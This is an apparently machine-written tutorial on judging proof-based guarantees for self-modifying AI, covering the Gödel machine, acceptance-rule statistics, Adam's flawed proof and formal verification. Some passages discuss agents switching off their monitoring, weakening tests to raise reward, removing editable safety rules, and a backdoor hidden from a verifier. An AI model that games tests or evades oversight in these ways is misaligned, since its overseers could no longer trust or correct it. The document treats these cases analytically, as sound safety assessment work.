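# How to assess safety and performance guarantees for self-modifying AI when the evidence is a proof and not an experiment

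## Self-modifying systems and the guarantees claimed for them

A self-modifying AI system is one whose own outputs change its code, prompts, tools, weights or learning rule, so that its later behaviour comes from the changed version. A chatbot is self-modifying if it rewrites its own instructions and then runs on them, but not if a developer rewrites them. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1960s, when I. J. Good described machines that design more capable successors. It distinguishes such machines from the learning programs of the time, such as Samuel's 1959 checkers program, which played better with experience but whose learning algorithm stayed fixed.

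People who build or theorise about self-modifying systems often claim that a system is safe, stable or sure to improve, based on a mathematical proof and few or no measurements.

### What can change

A coding agent that repairs bugs is built around a language model, a neural network that reads and produces text. The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which researchers call the scaffold. It consists of written instructions (the prompt), a record of earlier work, tools for searching files and running tests, and a loop that passes the model's output to the tools and their results back to the model.

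Suppose the agent's search tool returns so much text that the model loses track of the bug, and the agent writes a more selective version. The version in use is the incumbent, and the modified version is the candidate. The acceptance rule is the procedure that determines whether the candidate replaces the incumbent. If it does, the agent uses the new search tool for every later repair and every later edit to its tools.

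An edit like this leaves the language model unchanged. Ren and colleagues describe changes to the scaffold as typically faster and easier to reverse than changes to the model. An engineer can restore the old search tool from a backup, but by then the agent may have used the new one to make ten further edits.

The agent could also change the model's weights, the numbers in the network that training adjusts. For example, it might collect its successful repairs and train the model on them. This takes longer, but the gain can carry over to many tasks. The change is also harder to inspect, because a reviewer cannot compare two sets of several billion numbers by reading them, as they could with two versions of a search tool.

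The learning rule, the procedure that turns experience into new weights, is at a deeper level still. The coding agent reaches this level when it edits its own training script, such as the part that sets how far each example moves the weights. Research on this kind of change is decades old. Ren and colleagues cite two early examples. In 1991, Bengio and co-workers gave the rule for adjusting a network's connections its own parameters, so that the rule could itself be learned. In 1993, Schmidhuber described a network that learned to modify its own weights while receiving error or reward signals as inputs.

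Last, the agent could change the procedure that proposes and approves changes, for example by rewriting the prompt that generates ideas for new tools or the rule for accepting changes. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat described in 1983, worked partly at this level because it stored its problem-solving heuristics as pieces of code that it could generate, modify and test. According to Ren and colleagues, its practical success depended heavily on a human user who interpreted the outputs and removed unproductive heuristics by hand. Guarantees are most fragile at this level, because a proof about one acceptance rule does not carry over to the rule that replaces it.

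Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, divide self-modification into five "axes": the learning algorithm, the set of functions that the system can represent, its architecture, the computing substrate, and the scheduler that selects and approves edits. Some edits change only how a system searches for a predictor, while others change which predictors it can represent. In their example, a learner sorts numbers between −1 and 1 into two classes by the sign of a polynomial. Switching to another optimisation method changes how it searches the same set of polynomials, but raising the highest permitted degree by one lets it express new functions. Each such increase may look like an improvement on the available data, and without a cap the set grows without limit. The set that matters here is the reachable family, meaning all the predictors that a system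 could come to use by following its own modification policy.

### What a theorem delivers

A theorem assumes certain premises, and its conclusion holds in every case where they hold. From here on, "guarantee" means a theorem's conclusion about a system.

Wang and colleagues' main result is typical. It assumes that the data come from one unchanging source, that the error score lies between 0 and 1, that the validation data are independent of the training data, and that the system changes along one axis at a time unless the analyst has defined a joint reachable family. Under these assumptions, the system keeps its ability to learn, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the capacity of the reachable family stays below a fixed limit. One common measure of capacity, the VC dimension, is the largest number of examples that a family can label in every possible way. Polynomials of degree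 up to 10 on a line can do this for at most 11 points, so limiting the degree also limits the capacity.

Such a proof does not show that a particular coding agent meets the premises. If the bug reports in a project change in character from month to month, the theorem is still true but gives no information about an agent working on that project.

The guarantees that authors claim for self-modifying systems are mostly of five kinds.

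| Kind of guarantee | What it would mean for the coding agent |
|---|---|
| Optimality | No other edit open to the agent at that moment would have led to more repaired bugs on average. |
| Convergence | As the number of edits grows, the agent's tools come ever closer to one final form. |
| Stability | A small fault in one edit causes only a small and limited change in the behaviour of later versions. |
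| Learnability | With enough bug reports, the agent very probably comes close to the best performance available in its reachable family. |
| Limit on the risk of bad changes | The chance that the agent ever replaces its tools with worse ones is at most 5 per cent. |

A proof of one of these properties is seldom a proof of another. An agent can be stable even though it has converged on a bad search tool. Convergence theorems are also often asymptotic. They describe the limit of unlimited time, data or training, and don't by themselves establish what happens in the first thousand edits. Learnability is relative to the reachable family, and even the best member of that family may repair few bugs.

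Optimality is also relative, in this case to a utility function, which gives outcomes a numerical score. The best-known example is the Gödel machine, a theoretical design that rewrites its own code once it has proved that the rewrite raises expected utility. Wang and colleagues keep utility strictly separate from error because an edit can raise an agent's utility on the evidence it has but also enlarge the reachable family in a way that destroys the conditions under which the agent can learn. An assessor therefore needs to check which quantity improves in any claim that a system is "provably improving".

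### The statistics behind the guarantees

A loss is a number that measures how badly one attempt went. Let the coding agent's loss be 0 when a repair works and 1 when it fails. The expected loss, $R$, is the average over all the bug reports the agent might meet, weighted by how often each kind occurs. Nobody can observe it directly. The measured loss, $\hat R$, is the average over a finite sample. If the incumbent fixes the bugs in 120 of 200 stored reports, its measured loss is 80/200, or 0.40. Performance guarantees mostly concern expected loss, but a test always gives a measured loss.

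With these terms learnability has an exact form. For any margin $\varepsilon$ and any failure probability $\delta$, there is a number of examples beyond which the predictor $\hat h$ that the learner returns satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$R(\hat h) \le \inf_{h} R(h) + \varepsilon,$$

where $\inf_h R(h)$ is the lowest expected loss that the predictors in the family attain or approach. The required number of examples has to work for every possible source of data.

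Most theorems that relate measured loss to expected loss assume the data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.). This means that every report comes from the same distribution and no report influences which others appear. The assumption fails if the project moves to a new programming language halfway through, or if 30 of the 200 reports describe the same fault.

Under that assumption one can compute a confidence limit, a value that the unknown quantity will exceed only with a small, stated probability. For losses between 0 and 1, a standard result known as Hoeffding's inequality gives

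$$R \le \hat R + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, for a version that its developers fixed before anyone looked at the $n$ test reports. With 200 reports and $\delta = 0.05$ the added margin is about 0.087, so the upper limit on the incumbent's expected loss is about 0.49. The 5 per cent describes the procedure: over many repeated samples, the computed limit would fall below the true value at most one time in twenty.

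A significance level has a related use in choosing between two versions. It is the largest chance, fixed in advance, that a test will declare a candidate better when it is not. Suppose the candidate repairs 128 of the same 200 reports. Whether it passes at a significance level of 5 per cent depends on which reports it repairs. If it repairs all of the incumbent's 120 and eight more, the versions differ only on those eight, which all favour the candidate. If the two versions were equally good, each of the eight would be equally likely to favour either version, and all eight would favour the candidate with probability 1/256, about 0.4 per cent, so the candidate passes. If it instead repairs 28 new reports and fails on 20 old ones, the total is still 128, but two equally good versions would produce a split at least that favourable about 16 per cent of the time, so the candidate does not pass.

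A self-modifying system goes through such a test again and again, and the errors add up. The union bound limits the total: the chance that any of several errors occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances,

$$P(A_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } A_k) \le P(A_1) + \dots + P(A_k).$$

If twenty tests each have a 5 per cent chance of error, those chances add up to 100 per cent, which is a vacuous bound on the chance of at least one wrong acceptance because no probability can exceed it. The actual chance is about 64 per cent if none of the twenty candidates is an improvement and the tests are independent, each with exactly a 5 per cent chance of error. An assessor can keep the total, called the error budget, at 5 per cent by allowing each test a 0.25 per cent chance of error.

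The union bound holds even when the tests are not independent, which makes it useful for a series of edits that build on one another. But it requires each test's error chance to be correct, and self-modification can make those chances wrong. Wang and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that edits a program until the visible tests pass. The choice of edits then depends on the same evidence meant to test them, so the selection can overfit. If the agent designs its next search tool after seeing which of the 200 stored reports it failed, those reports are no longer a fresh sample for that tool, and the true error chance can be much higher than the nominal 5 per cent.

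### Why theory often comes first

Kriuk's independent monograph *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) defines a class of systems that perform well across diverse tasks and leave no settings for humans to tune. Kriuk states that no such system exists yet, but the book also covers the stability, safety and convergence of adaptive systems. It is reasonable to analyse a system before it is built, as engineers do with bridges, but engineers can check their methods against existing bridges. A theorist of unbuilt systems may have no comparable case.

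Other systems exist but are hard to test. To test whether an agent would switch off its own monitoring, someone has to give it control of that monitoring, and outside a well-sealed environment, an agent that did switch it off would cause harm during the test itself. Testing can also take too long. Evaluating a thousand successive edits for one day each would take nearly three years, and the developers may well have replaced the language model by then.

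No finite set of tests can establish that every future version of a system will have a property, since the version that will write the five-hundredth edit does not exist during testing. A proof can establish this by induction. If the first version has the property and every accepted edit preserves it, then every later version has it. The argument is valid, but whether its conclusion holds depends almost entirely on the second premise. An assessor should ask how anyone knows that every accepted edit preserves the property, including edits to the rule for accepting edits.

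All these reasons lose much of their force when a system already runs and could safely go through a week of tests.

Guarantees for self-modifying systems are already a practical concern. In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. By the company's count, as Mint reported in *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. "Leads" means that Claude does most of the work under a person's general instruction and oversight. Anthropic found full autonomy in no area that it measured. It concedes, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that no standard method exists and that having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky. Outside checks are also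 limited. METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

Whoever has to judge a guarantee for a self-modifying system can take the work in this order:

1. Restate the theorem with all its premises, and check the proof.
2. Compare the premises with the running system.
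3. Put numbers into the bounds.
4. Find out what tests can add.
5. Set a rule for accepting modifications.
6. Decide how much weight the claim can carry.

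## Restating the theorem and checking its proof

A claim about a self-modifying system usually reaches the assessor in a short form, such as "the agent provably never gets worse". Nobody can check that sentence, because it leaves open what "worse" means, how long the promise holds and under which conditions. It helps to rewrite every such claim in one shape:

> For every system with premises $A_1$ to $A_n$, quantity $Q$ meets limit $B$, with probability $p$, by time $t$.

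For the coding agent, the restated theorem might be as follows. If the developers test each of up to twenty candidates on 200 new i.i.d. bug reports that had no influence on its design, and accept it only at a significance level of 0.25 per cent, then with probability at least 95 per cent no accepted candidate has a higher expected loss than the incumbent it replaced. This version is longer and less impressive than the original, but a person can check each part of it.

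Five entries cause most of the trouble:

- The object. A guarantee may cover one frozen version, a training procedure, or the whole series of versions. A proof about version 1 is not a proof about version 2.
- The utility. $Q$ may be the expected loss, a benchmark score or a total of rewards.
- The comparison. "Better" may mean better than the incumbent, better than every other edit open to the system, or better than making no edit.
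- Finite or asymptotic. If the theorem gives no time, the assessor writes "no time given" in place of $t$ and keeps the phrase in the sentence.
- The constants. Suppose a theorem limits the average loss to $c/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps, and losses never exceed 1. With $c = 1000$ the bound is vacuous for the first million steps.

### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

The Gödel machine has one of the strongest-sounding guarantees in the field, since its theorem calls every rewrite "globally optimal". The design, which comes from Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, is a computer with a single life of $T$ time steps. Its initial software has two parts that run side by side. A problem solver, which can be any existing learning algorithm, deals with the environment, and a proof searcher looks for provably useful changes to the software. The machine's goal is utility, typically the expected sum of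 all rewards still to come:

$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = time}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right].$$

Here $s$ is the machine's complete state (including its code), $Env$ is the state of the environment, $r(\tau)$ is the reward at step $\tau$, and $\mu$ is a probability distribution over the environment's possible reactions.

The proof searcher derives theorems from six groups of axioms. Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the machine's state. Reward axioms define the cost of computation and what counts as a reward; in one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular input bits are both 1. Environment axioms restrict how the environment can respond, and uncertainty axioms supply arithmetic, probability theory and rules for handling strings. Initial-state axioms list what the memory contained at the start, including the software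 itself. The software can contain this description of itself because a program can print its own code. Utility axioms define $u$.

The searcher tests small programs, called proof techniques, that write proofs. A proof technique can extend a proof only through a few fixed instructions. One of them appends an axiom, another applies an inference rule to earlier lines, and another records the present contents of some part of memory as an observed fact. A false inference therefore cannot enter the proof. A further instruction stores a candidate rewrite, the *switchprog*. The machine may run it only after proving a target theorem about it:

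$$u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=1), Env(t_1)] > u[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1)=0), Env(t_1)].$$

The left side is the utility if the machine switches to the candidate at time $t_1$, and the right side is the utility if it keeps running its current code. If the machine proves such a theorem before $t_1$, it sets the switch bit to 1 and runs the candidate, which may overwrite almost everything, including the proof searcher.

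Schmidhuber's Global Optimality Theorem depends on what the right-hand side, the utility of keeping the present code, includes. Keeping the present code means continuing to search, so its utility already includes the value of every better rewrite the searcher would find later. A proof that switching has higher utility is therefore also a proof that switching now is better than waiting for those rewrites. Utility also counts all future reward, so the proof has to account for whatever the new code will do, including its own later rewrites. This answers the worry that only the first rewrite is safe and that the new code could then ruin everything.

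In the standard form, the theorem is that for every machine with a formalisable utility function and consistent axioms, each rewrite that follows a proved target theorem has a higher expected utility than continuing to search with the present code. Given the premises, this holds with probability 1, but the theorem includes no time bound.

A rewrite is "optimal" here if adopting it now has higher expected utility than continuing to search. Suppose utility is the number of bugs that a coding agent will repair in the rest of its life. If the agent keeps searching, the expected number is 900. A candidate rewrite would raise it to 950. Another rewrite would raise it to 2,000, but neither the present software nor the candidate would find the proof for it within the agent's lifetime. The agent therefore adopts the candidate, and the change is globally optimal in Schmidhuber's sense. If the present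 searcher would reach the better rewrite tomorrow, the expected number from waiting would be nearly 2,000, and the target theorem for the weaker candidate would be false.

The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but for "higher utility" to be a fact about the world, they must also be true of this machine and its environment. Consistent axioms never yield both a statement and its negation, but they can still be false. Suppose the reward axioms credit the agent with a repair whenever the tests pass. The agent could then prove, without contradiction, that weakening the tests raises its utility, and it would repair fewer bugs. Schmidhuber comes close to this point when he remarks that all physical hardware is prone to error. He suggests that a probabilistic version, whose theorems hold only with some probability, may be the most realistic.

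Third, the machine ignores improvements that it cannot prove. Schmidhuber concedes that for some environments and utility functions, it never proves any target theorem. The machine then never changes, and it satisfies the Global Optimality Theorem trivially, because the theorem covers only rewrites that take place. His examples of easy proofs are modest, such as doubling the speed of a subroutine with negligible overhead, or an environment where repeatedly pressing a lever yields the maximum reward.

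The theorem addresses safety only if the utility function does. The machine may change its own utility function if the old one favours the change, and Schmidhuber notes that it may delete its proof searcher in environments where becoming "dumb" is rewarded most. He also offers a relaxed target theorem that replaces $>$ with $\geq$, which weakens the guarantee from "better than waiting" to "no worse than waiting".

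The missing time limit is the theorem's most serious practical gap. A separate result bounds the search time. If some proof technique $w$ would find a proof of difficulty $k$ in $f(k)$ steps, the initial searcher needs at most a constant times $f(k)$ steps. The constant is on the order of $1/P(w)$, where $P(w)$ is the share of search time that the searcher gives to $w$. In Schmidhuber's example, $P(w) = K^{-l(w)}$ for a technique of $l(w)$ instructions in a language with $K$ possible instructions. With 32 possible instructions and a technique 20 instructions long, $P(w) = 2^{-100}$ and the constant is about $10^{30}$. If the technique itself runs for 1,000 steps, the bound allows the searcher about $10^{33}$ steps, or about 40 million billion years at a billion steps per second. The searcher might finish much sooner, but no theorem rules out the longer time.

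Schmidhuber criticises earlier methods for constants of this kind, which are often far above $10^{1000}$. He argues that a Gödel machine can shrink its own constant by rewriting its proof searcher. That is correct, but the machine must first find the proof that justifies the rewrite, using the original searcher at its original speed.

Nobody has built a full Gödel machine. Ren and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, mention a 2012 attempt to work towards an implementation, and *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) still calls the design "a theoretical idea". Later systems keep the name but use empirical evidence instead of a proof. The Darwin Gödel Machine scores new agents on coding benchmarks, and Statistical Gödel Machines use statistical tests.

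### Two borrowed guarantees

Papers about other systems sometimes connect those systems to the Gödel machine to use its theorem. This connection requires additional premises, which often matter more than the theorem.

In the Huxley-Gödel Machine (Wenyi Wang, Piotr Piekos and others, 2025), coding agents produce modified copies of themselves, forming a family tree. The system has to choose which agent to develop further. An agent with a high score may have poor descendants, so the system bases its choice on clade metaproductivity (CMP), which combines the performance of all the descendants in an agent's branch. According to the summary in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel paper's main theorem is that access to the true CMP is enough, under certain assumptions, to simulate the Gödel machine.

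The experiments estimate CMP from the descendants produced so far, because its true value depends on descendants that do not exist yet. Suppose, for simplicity, that CMP is a success rate, that it is 0.62 for one agent and 0.60 for another, and that the system has 50 independent test results from each agent's branch. The agent with the lower CMP then has the higher measured rate about 38 per cent of the time. The theorem remains true, but it is about a procedure that never makes this mistake. To extend it to the running system, we would have to prove how much optimality is lost for a given error in the estimate.

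A more recent paper, *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), applies the theorem to programs that inspect themselves. In its construction, a simulator runs a program's source code for a limited number of steps, an evaluator judges the result, and a modifier rewrites the code based on that judgment. Kleene's recursion theorem, a classical result about computable functions, guarantees that some program behaves exactly as if all three parts had been applied to its own source code. The abstract claims an equivalence with the Gödel machine that "transfers the global optimality guarantee", and a quick reader could conclude that a language model that examines itself makes optimal changes.

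The optimality proof depends on substitutions and additions made in the appendix. Zhang and colleagues replace the evaluator with a proof checker that accepts a change only if it comes with a valid proof of Schmidhuber's target theorem, replace the modifier with Schmidhuber's proof searcher, and add a set of axioms and a utility function. Their equivalence theorem amounts to the observation that the resulting program is a Gödel machine in another notation, so it has the same optimality. A language model that rereads its own transcript and rates a new prompt as an improvement has neither a proof checker nor a proof searcher. Zhang and colleagues find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, and the threshold in their subtitle is a conjecture.

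A result that relies on another theorem also inherits its weaknesses. The optimality proof relies on consistency to ensure that a formally proved comparison of utilities is true, which is the gap described above. The equivalence also matches the order of rewrites and the machine's inputs and outputs between them, but not how long they take. A simulated Gödel machine that runs ten times slower could therefore count as equivalent, although Schmidhuber's utility function penalizes computing time.

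Other results in the same appendix are more useful to an assessor. One is that no program can correctly decide, for every possible successor, whether its performance reaches a given threshold. An acceptance rule that never accepts a bad successor must therefore also reject some good ones. Another is that any safety rule inside the code a system can rewrite can be removed by some sequence of modifications, so unconditional protection has to come from outside the system's write access. This does not imply that a given agent will make those modifications. But if the coding agent's prompt contains the rule "never edit the tests" and the agent can edit its prompt, a proof cannot simply assume that the rule will remain in force.

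### Checking a proof by hand: the case of Adam

Once the statement is clear, the assessor can check the proof, mainly by writing next to each step the premise or earlier line that justifies it. Steps that depend on a sign or an ordering ("since this term is never negative") need extra scrutiny and are worth testing with small numbers. A single counterexample in one dimension is enough to disprove a general theorem.

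Adam shows how long a gap of this kind can go unnoticed. It is an optimiser, a rule for adjusting a network's weights during training, and Kingma and Ba published it in 2015 with a proof of convergence. For each batch of data the gradient $g_t$ measures how steeply the loss rises as a weight $x$ increases. Adam keeps running averages of the gradient and of its square, and divides one by the root of the other:

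$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) g_t, \quad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2) g_t^2, \quad x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha_t \frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}}.$$

The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how slowly the averages forget, and $\alpha_t$ is the step size. The guarantee was about regret, the total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed value of $x$:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_t) - \min_x \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x).$$

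Kingma and Ba claimed that the average regret $R_T/T$, measured against the best fixed choice in hindsight, goes to zero for convex losses with bounded gradients. This is an asymptotic guarantee about a training procedure.

The error was in a sign. Reddi, Kale and Kumar (2019), in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond*, showed that the proof treats the quantity

$$\Gamma_{t+1} = \frac{\sqrt{v_{t+1}}}{\alpha_{t+1}} - \frac{\sqrt{v_t}}{\alpha_t}$$

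as if it could never be negative. This means that the factor by which Adam multiplies the gradient average never grows. For ordinary gradient descent with shrinking steps this is true. Adam, however, forgets old gradients, so $v_t$ can fall quickly after a large one, and the factor then jumps up.

The counterexample needs only one weight, $x$, between −1 and 1, and three loss functions that repeat forever: $Cx$, $-x$ and $-x$, with $C$ greater than 2. With $C = 3$, the losses over one cycle add up to $x$, so the best choice is $x = -1$. The construction sets $\beta_1 = 0$ and $\beta_2 = 1/(1+C^2) = 0.1$. After a few cycles $v$ settles into a repeating pattern. If the step size $\alpha$ is nearly constant and $x$ is away from the ends of the interval, Adam then moves as follows.

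| Loss function | Gradient | $v$ | Move of $x$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3x$ | 3 | 8.21 | $-1.05\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.72 | $+0.76\alpha$ |
| $-x$ | −1 | 1.07 | $+0.97\alpha$ |

The large gradient points in the right direction, but Adam divides it by a large number. The divisor has shrunk by the time the two small gradients arrive, so each cycle moves $x$ by $0.68\alpha$ in the wrong direction until it reaches +1, the worst point in the interval. The losses of one cycle total 1 there, against −1 at the best point, so the average regret tends to 2/3. The table also shows the faulty step, because $\sqrt{v}$ falls from 2.86 to 1.31 between the first two rows, which makes $\Gamma$ negative.

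Nobody trains a network with $\beta_2 = 0.1$, but Reddi and colleagues also proved that a counterexample exists for every pair of settings with $\beta_1 < \sqrt{\beta_2}$, a condition that typical settings meet. They ran one with $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.99$. The slope was 1010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, so the slopes in each cycle add up to +10 and −1 is again the best point, but Adam again went to +1. An earlier version of the paper won one of three Best Paper awards at ICLR 2018, according to *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022).

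Reddi and colleagues also proposed a repair, AMSGrad, which divides by the root of the largest $v$ so far. In the example with $C = 3$, the divisor then stays near 2.86, and each cycle moves $x$ by about $0.35\alpha$ in the right direction. But Tran and Le (2019), in *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, found a fault in AMSGrad's convergence proof. The proof treated settings that change over time as if they were equal, as the original Adam proof had. They supplied a new proof and a modified algorithm. Anyone who had checked only the step that Reddi and colleagues criticised would have missed this fault.

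*On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026) removed the condition on the settings. For every $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ from 0 up to but not including 1, it constructs a problem with slopes no steeper than 3 on which Adam's average regret stays above zero. It also discusses other work showing that, for a fixed problem, some settings make Adam converge. The two results are compatible because the first is "for every choice of settings there is a problem on which Adam fails", and the second is "for such a problem there are settings that work". An assessor who restates a theorem has to keep "for every" and "there is" in their original order, because swapping them can turn a true statement into a false one.

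The size of the failure matters as well. Heilman and Mohanty use slopes of $2+\delta$, −1 and −1, and for small enough $\delta$ the average regret tends to $2\delta/3$. With the common settings $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, and without the small constant that practical versions add to the divisor, their formulas imply that Adam drifts the wrong way only if $\delta$ is below about 0.00005. The average regret is then at most about 0.00004. The theorem "average regret goes to zero" is false for this example, but an engineer would hardly notice. The failure can be much larger on other problems, as the experiment with slopes of 1010 and −10 shows.

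Reddi and colleagues report that practitioners had already seen Adam-like methods fail to converge in some applications, such as those with very many possible outputs, so the counterexample explained a real problem. But many of the best-known language models were trained with Adam or close variants of it. Heilman and Mohanty list BERT, GPT-3, Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3, all with settings to which the 2018 counterexamples apply, and they observe that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, which has better guarantees. So a method can work even though its proof failed, and its success is not evidence that the proof was right. An assessor who finds a hole in the proof for a self-modifying system should conclude that the guarantee is gone, but whether the system performs well has to be measured.

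### What a machine-checked proof covers

A proof assistant such as Lean or Isabelle is a program in which people write definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. Its small core, the kernel, checks every inference. The kernel would have rejected the original Adam proof at the step that requires $\Gamma$ never to be negative, because there is no proof of that.

The kernel checks that the conclusion follows from the definitions and axioms, but it cannot check whether these describe the running system. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang, Wang and Krishnamurthy, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three systems that coordinate several computers and whose developers had given machine-checked proofs of correctness. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that linked the proved part to the network and the file system, and the rest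 were in the specifications and the verification tools. None was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct.

A coding agent could fail in the same ways. Its developers might prove that the acceptance rule only replaces the current version with a candidate that has a lower measured loss. The specification is wrong if the loss doesn't penalize repairs that break another feature. The interface fails if the script that runs the tests returns a loss of 0 when it crashes. The kernel would find no error in the proof in either case.

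Rounding is a third source of trouble. Proofs usually treat numbers as exact, but computers store only a limited number of digits. In standard double precision, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi, Csendes and colleagues exploited such effects to fool a program that, in exact arithmetic, determines whether any small change to an input can alter a network's answer. They built networks whose actual robustness differed radically from the value the verifier computed, and they used the same method to hide a backdoor that the verifier missed completely. A system that modifies its own weights could arrive at weights that the verifier misjudges in this way without anyone intending it, especially if its acceptance rule rewards a good result from the verifier.

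In 2026 a language model can write a long proof much faster than a referee can read it, and can produce another version within minutes if the referee finds a hole. Repeated submission creates a selection effect. Suppose a referee overlooks the flaw in one out of ten flawed proofs, independently each time. If the model submits twenty flawed proofs of a false theorem, the chance that at least one gets through is about 88 per cent. Assessors should therefore ask how many earlier versions there were, just as they would ask how many candidates a developer tested before reporting the best.

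Formal proofs remove most of this problem because the kernel checks every step, so the reviewer mainly has to check the statement. A model pushed to produce a proof may give a theorem whose premises nothing can satisfy. For example, a theorem might assume an infinite series of accepted edits, each of which lowers the expected loss by at least 0.01, with losses between 0 and 1. After 101 edits the loss would be below zero, so no such series exists. These premises imply every statement, including that the agent never deletes a test, and the kernel will accept the proof.

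The assessor can remedy this by using the time saved on the proof to read the definitions. The assessor can also ask for one concrete system that satisfies all the premises, which rules out contradictions like the one above. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, which reveals any step the author left unproved. If the self-modifying system writes the proofs for its own edits, people should set the definitions and the theorem statement beforehand, and the system should be unable to change them. Otherwise it can make a proof succeed by weakening the theorem.

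## Comparing convergence and stability premises with the running system

After checking the proof, the assessor compares each premise with the running system. Convergence and stability theorems need particular care because most come from fields where the learner could not rewrite its update rule or produce its own data.

### How the proofs work

Most of these theorems use one of three arguments. A contraction argument shows that every update brings any two starting points closer together. Let $\theta$ stand for the system's adjustable parameters and $G$ for one update. The premise is that some factor $q$ below 1 satisfies, for every pair of points,

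$$\|G(\theta) - G(\theta')\| \le q\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that $G$ leaves exactly one point unchanged and that repeated updates approach it from any starting point. With $q = 0.5$, ten updates reduce the distance to about 0.1 per cent of its original value.

The argument assumes the same $G$ in every round. Suppose a system alternates between two rules for a number $x$, one that halves it and one that moves it halfway towards 1. Each rule is a contraction with $q = 0.5$. Applied alone, the first would make $x$ converge to 0 and the second would make it converge to 1. Alternating them makes $x$ settle into a cycle between 1/3 and 2/3.

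A Lyapunov function is a quantity $V$, similar to energy, that is zero at the desired state, positive everywhere else, and never rises as the system runs:

$$V(x_{t+1}) \le V(x_t).$$

A pendulum with friction is the usual example. If $V$ grows with distance from the desired state, the system can never move arbitrarily far from it. To show that the system also reaches that state, the prover has to show that $V$ keeps falling towards zero.

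A Lyapunov function $V$ proves stability for one set of equations, so a separate proof for each version of a system does not show that the system stays stable as it changes versions. For example, suppose a system's state is two numbers, $x$ and $y$. Rule A replaces $x$ with $2y$ and sets $y$ to 0, and rule B replaces $y$ with $2x$ and sets $x$ to 0. Applying either rule twice brings both numbers to 0, so each rule is stable on its own. But if the system starts at $x = 1$, $y = 0$ and alternates between the rules, beginning with B, the non-zero number goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and so on. A proof for the whole series of versions needs a single $V$ that no permitted rule can increase.

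Stochastic approximation deals with noisy data. Here $h$ is the average direction of the update and $a_t$ is the step size:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + a_t\,\big(h(\theta_t) + \text{noise}_t\big), \qquad \sum a_t = \infty, \quad \sum a_t^2 < \infty.$$

The steps sum to infinity, so the learner can move as far as it needs to, but they shrink fast enough for the noise to average out. The choice $a_t = 1/t$ meets both conditions and gives a running average. If a coding agent tracks its repair rate this way and the true rate stays at 0.6, the estimate converges to 0.6. If the rate rises to 0.8 after 1,000 repairs, the estimate is only about 0.7 after another 1,000, and it adjusts ever more slowly. The noise must also average zero given everything that came before, which fails if the agent starts to choose the easier bugs.

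Self-modification can violate four premises that convergence and stability proofs often share: the environment stays fixed, the update rule stays fixed, the designers know the system's structure, and the data do not depend on the learner.

### Marking each premise

The assessor lists every premise in a table and marks each one as true by construction, measured, plausible, or known to be false. For a claim that a coding agent's nightly training converges, the table might look like this.

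| Premise | Mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The update rule never changes | True by construction | The agent has no write access to the training script |
| The step sizes shrink as required | True by construction | The script sets them to $1/t$ |
| The mix of bug reports stays the same | Measured | Twelve monthly samples show no clear change |
| The noise averages zero | Plausible | Nobody has checked how the agent selects bugs |
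| The data do not depend on the agent | Known to be false | The agent trains on its own repairs |

Someone should try to break each premise labeled "true by construction", for instance by looking for another way to reach the training script. A measurement needs a date and a version number, because it may no longer hold after an edit to the agent. If a premise is only plausible, the claim should state it as a condition, as in "training converges if the noise averages to zero".

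A false premise, like a gap in the proof, removes the guarantee, but training may still converge. Sengupta (2026) writes in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* that "violating a theorem's hypotheses voids its certificate but does not negate its conclusion". Developers can respond by changing the system to make the premise true, finding a theorem that doesn't require it, or measuring the outcome directly.

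The same comparison is useful for published claims. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) uses Lyapunov-type certificates, among other tools, to derive conditions under which a self-improving system's capability $I$ runs away, and controls that prevent it. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, who wrote the paper, advertise "No simulation needed". In one theorem, if capability grows at a rate of at least $aI^p$ with $p > 1$, it becomes infinite within $I(0)^{1-p}/(a(p-1))$. With $I(0) = 1$, $p = 2$ and $a = 0.1$ per year, this limit is ten years.

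One structural assumption Jafari and colleagues make is that the rate of change varies smoothly with capability and resources. An agent that abruptly replaces its learning rule may not satisfy this, and they leave discontinuities to future work. They also assume that capability never becomes negative. Because their scale sets capability to zero at a reference date, any edit that makes the system worse than it was then would break this assumption.

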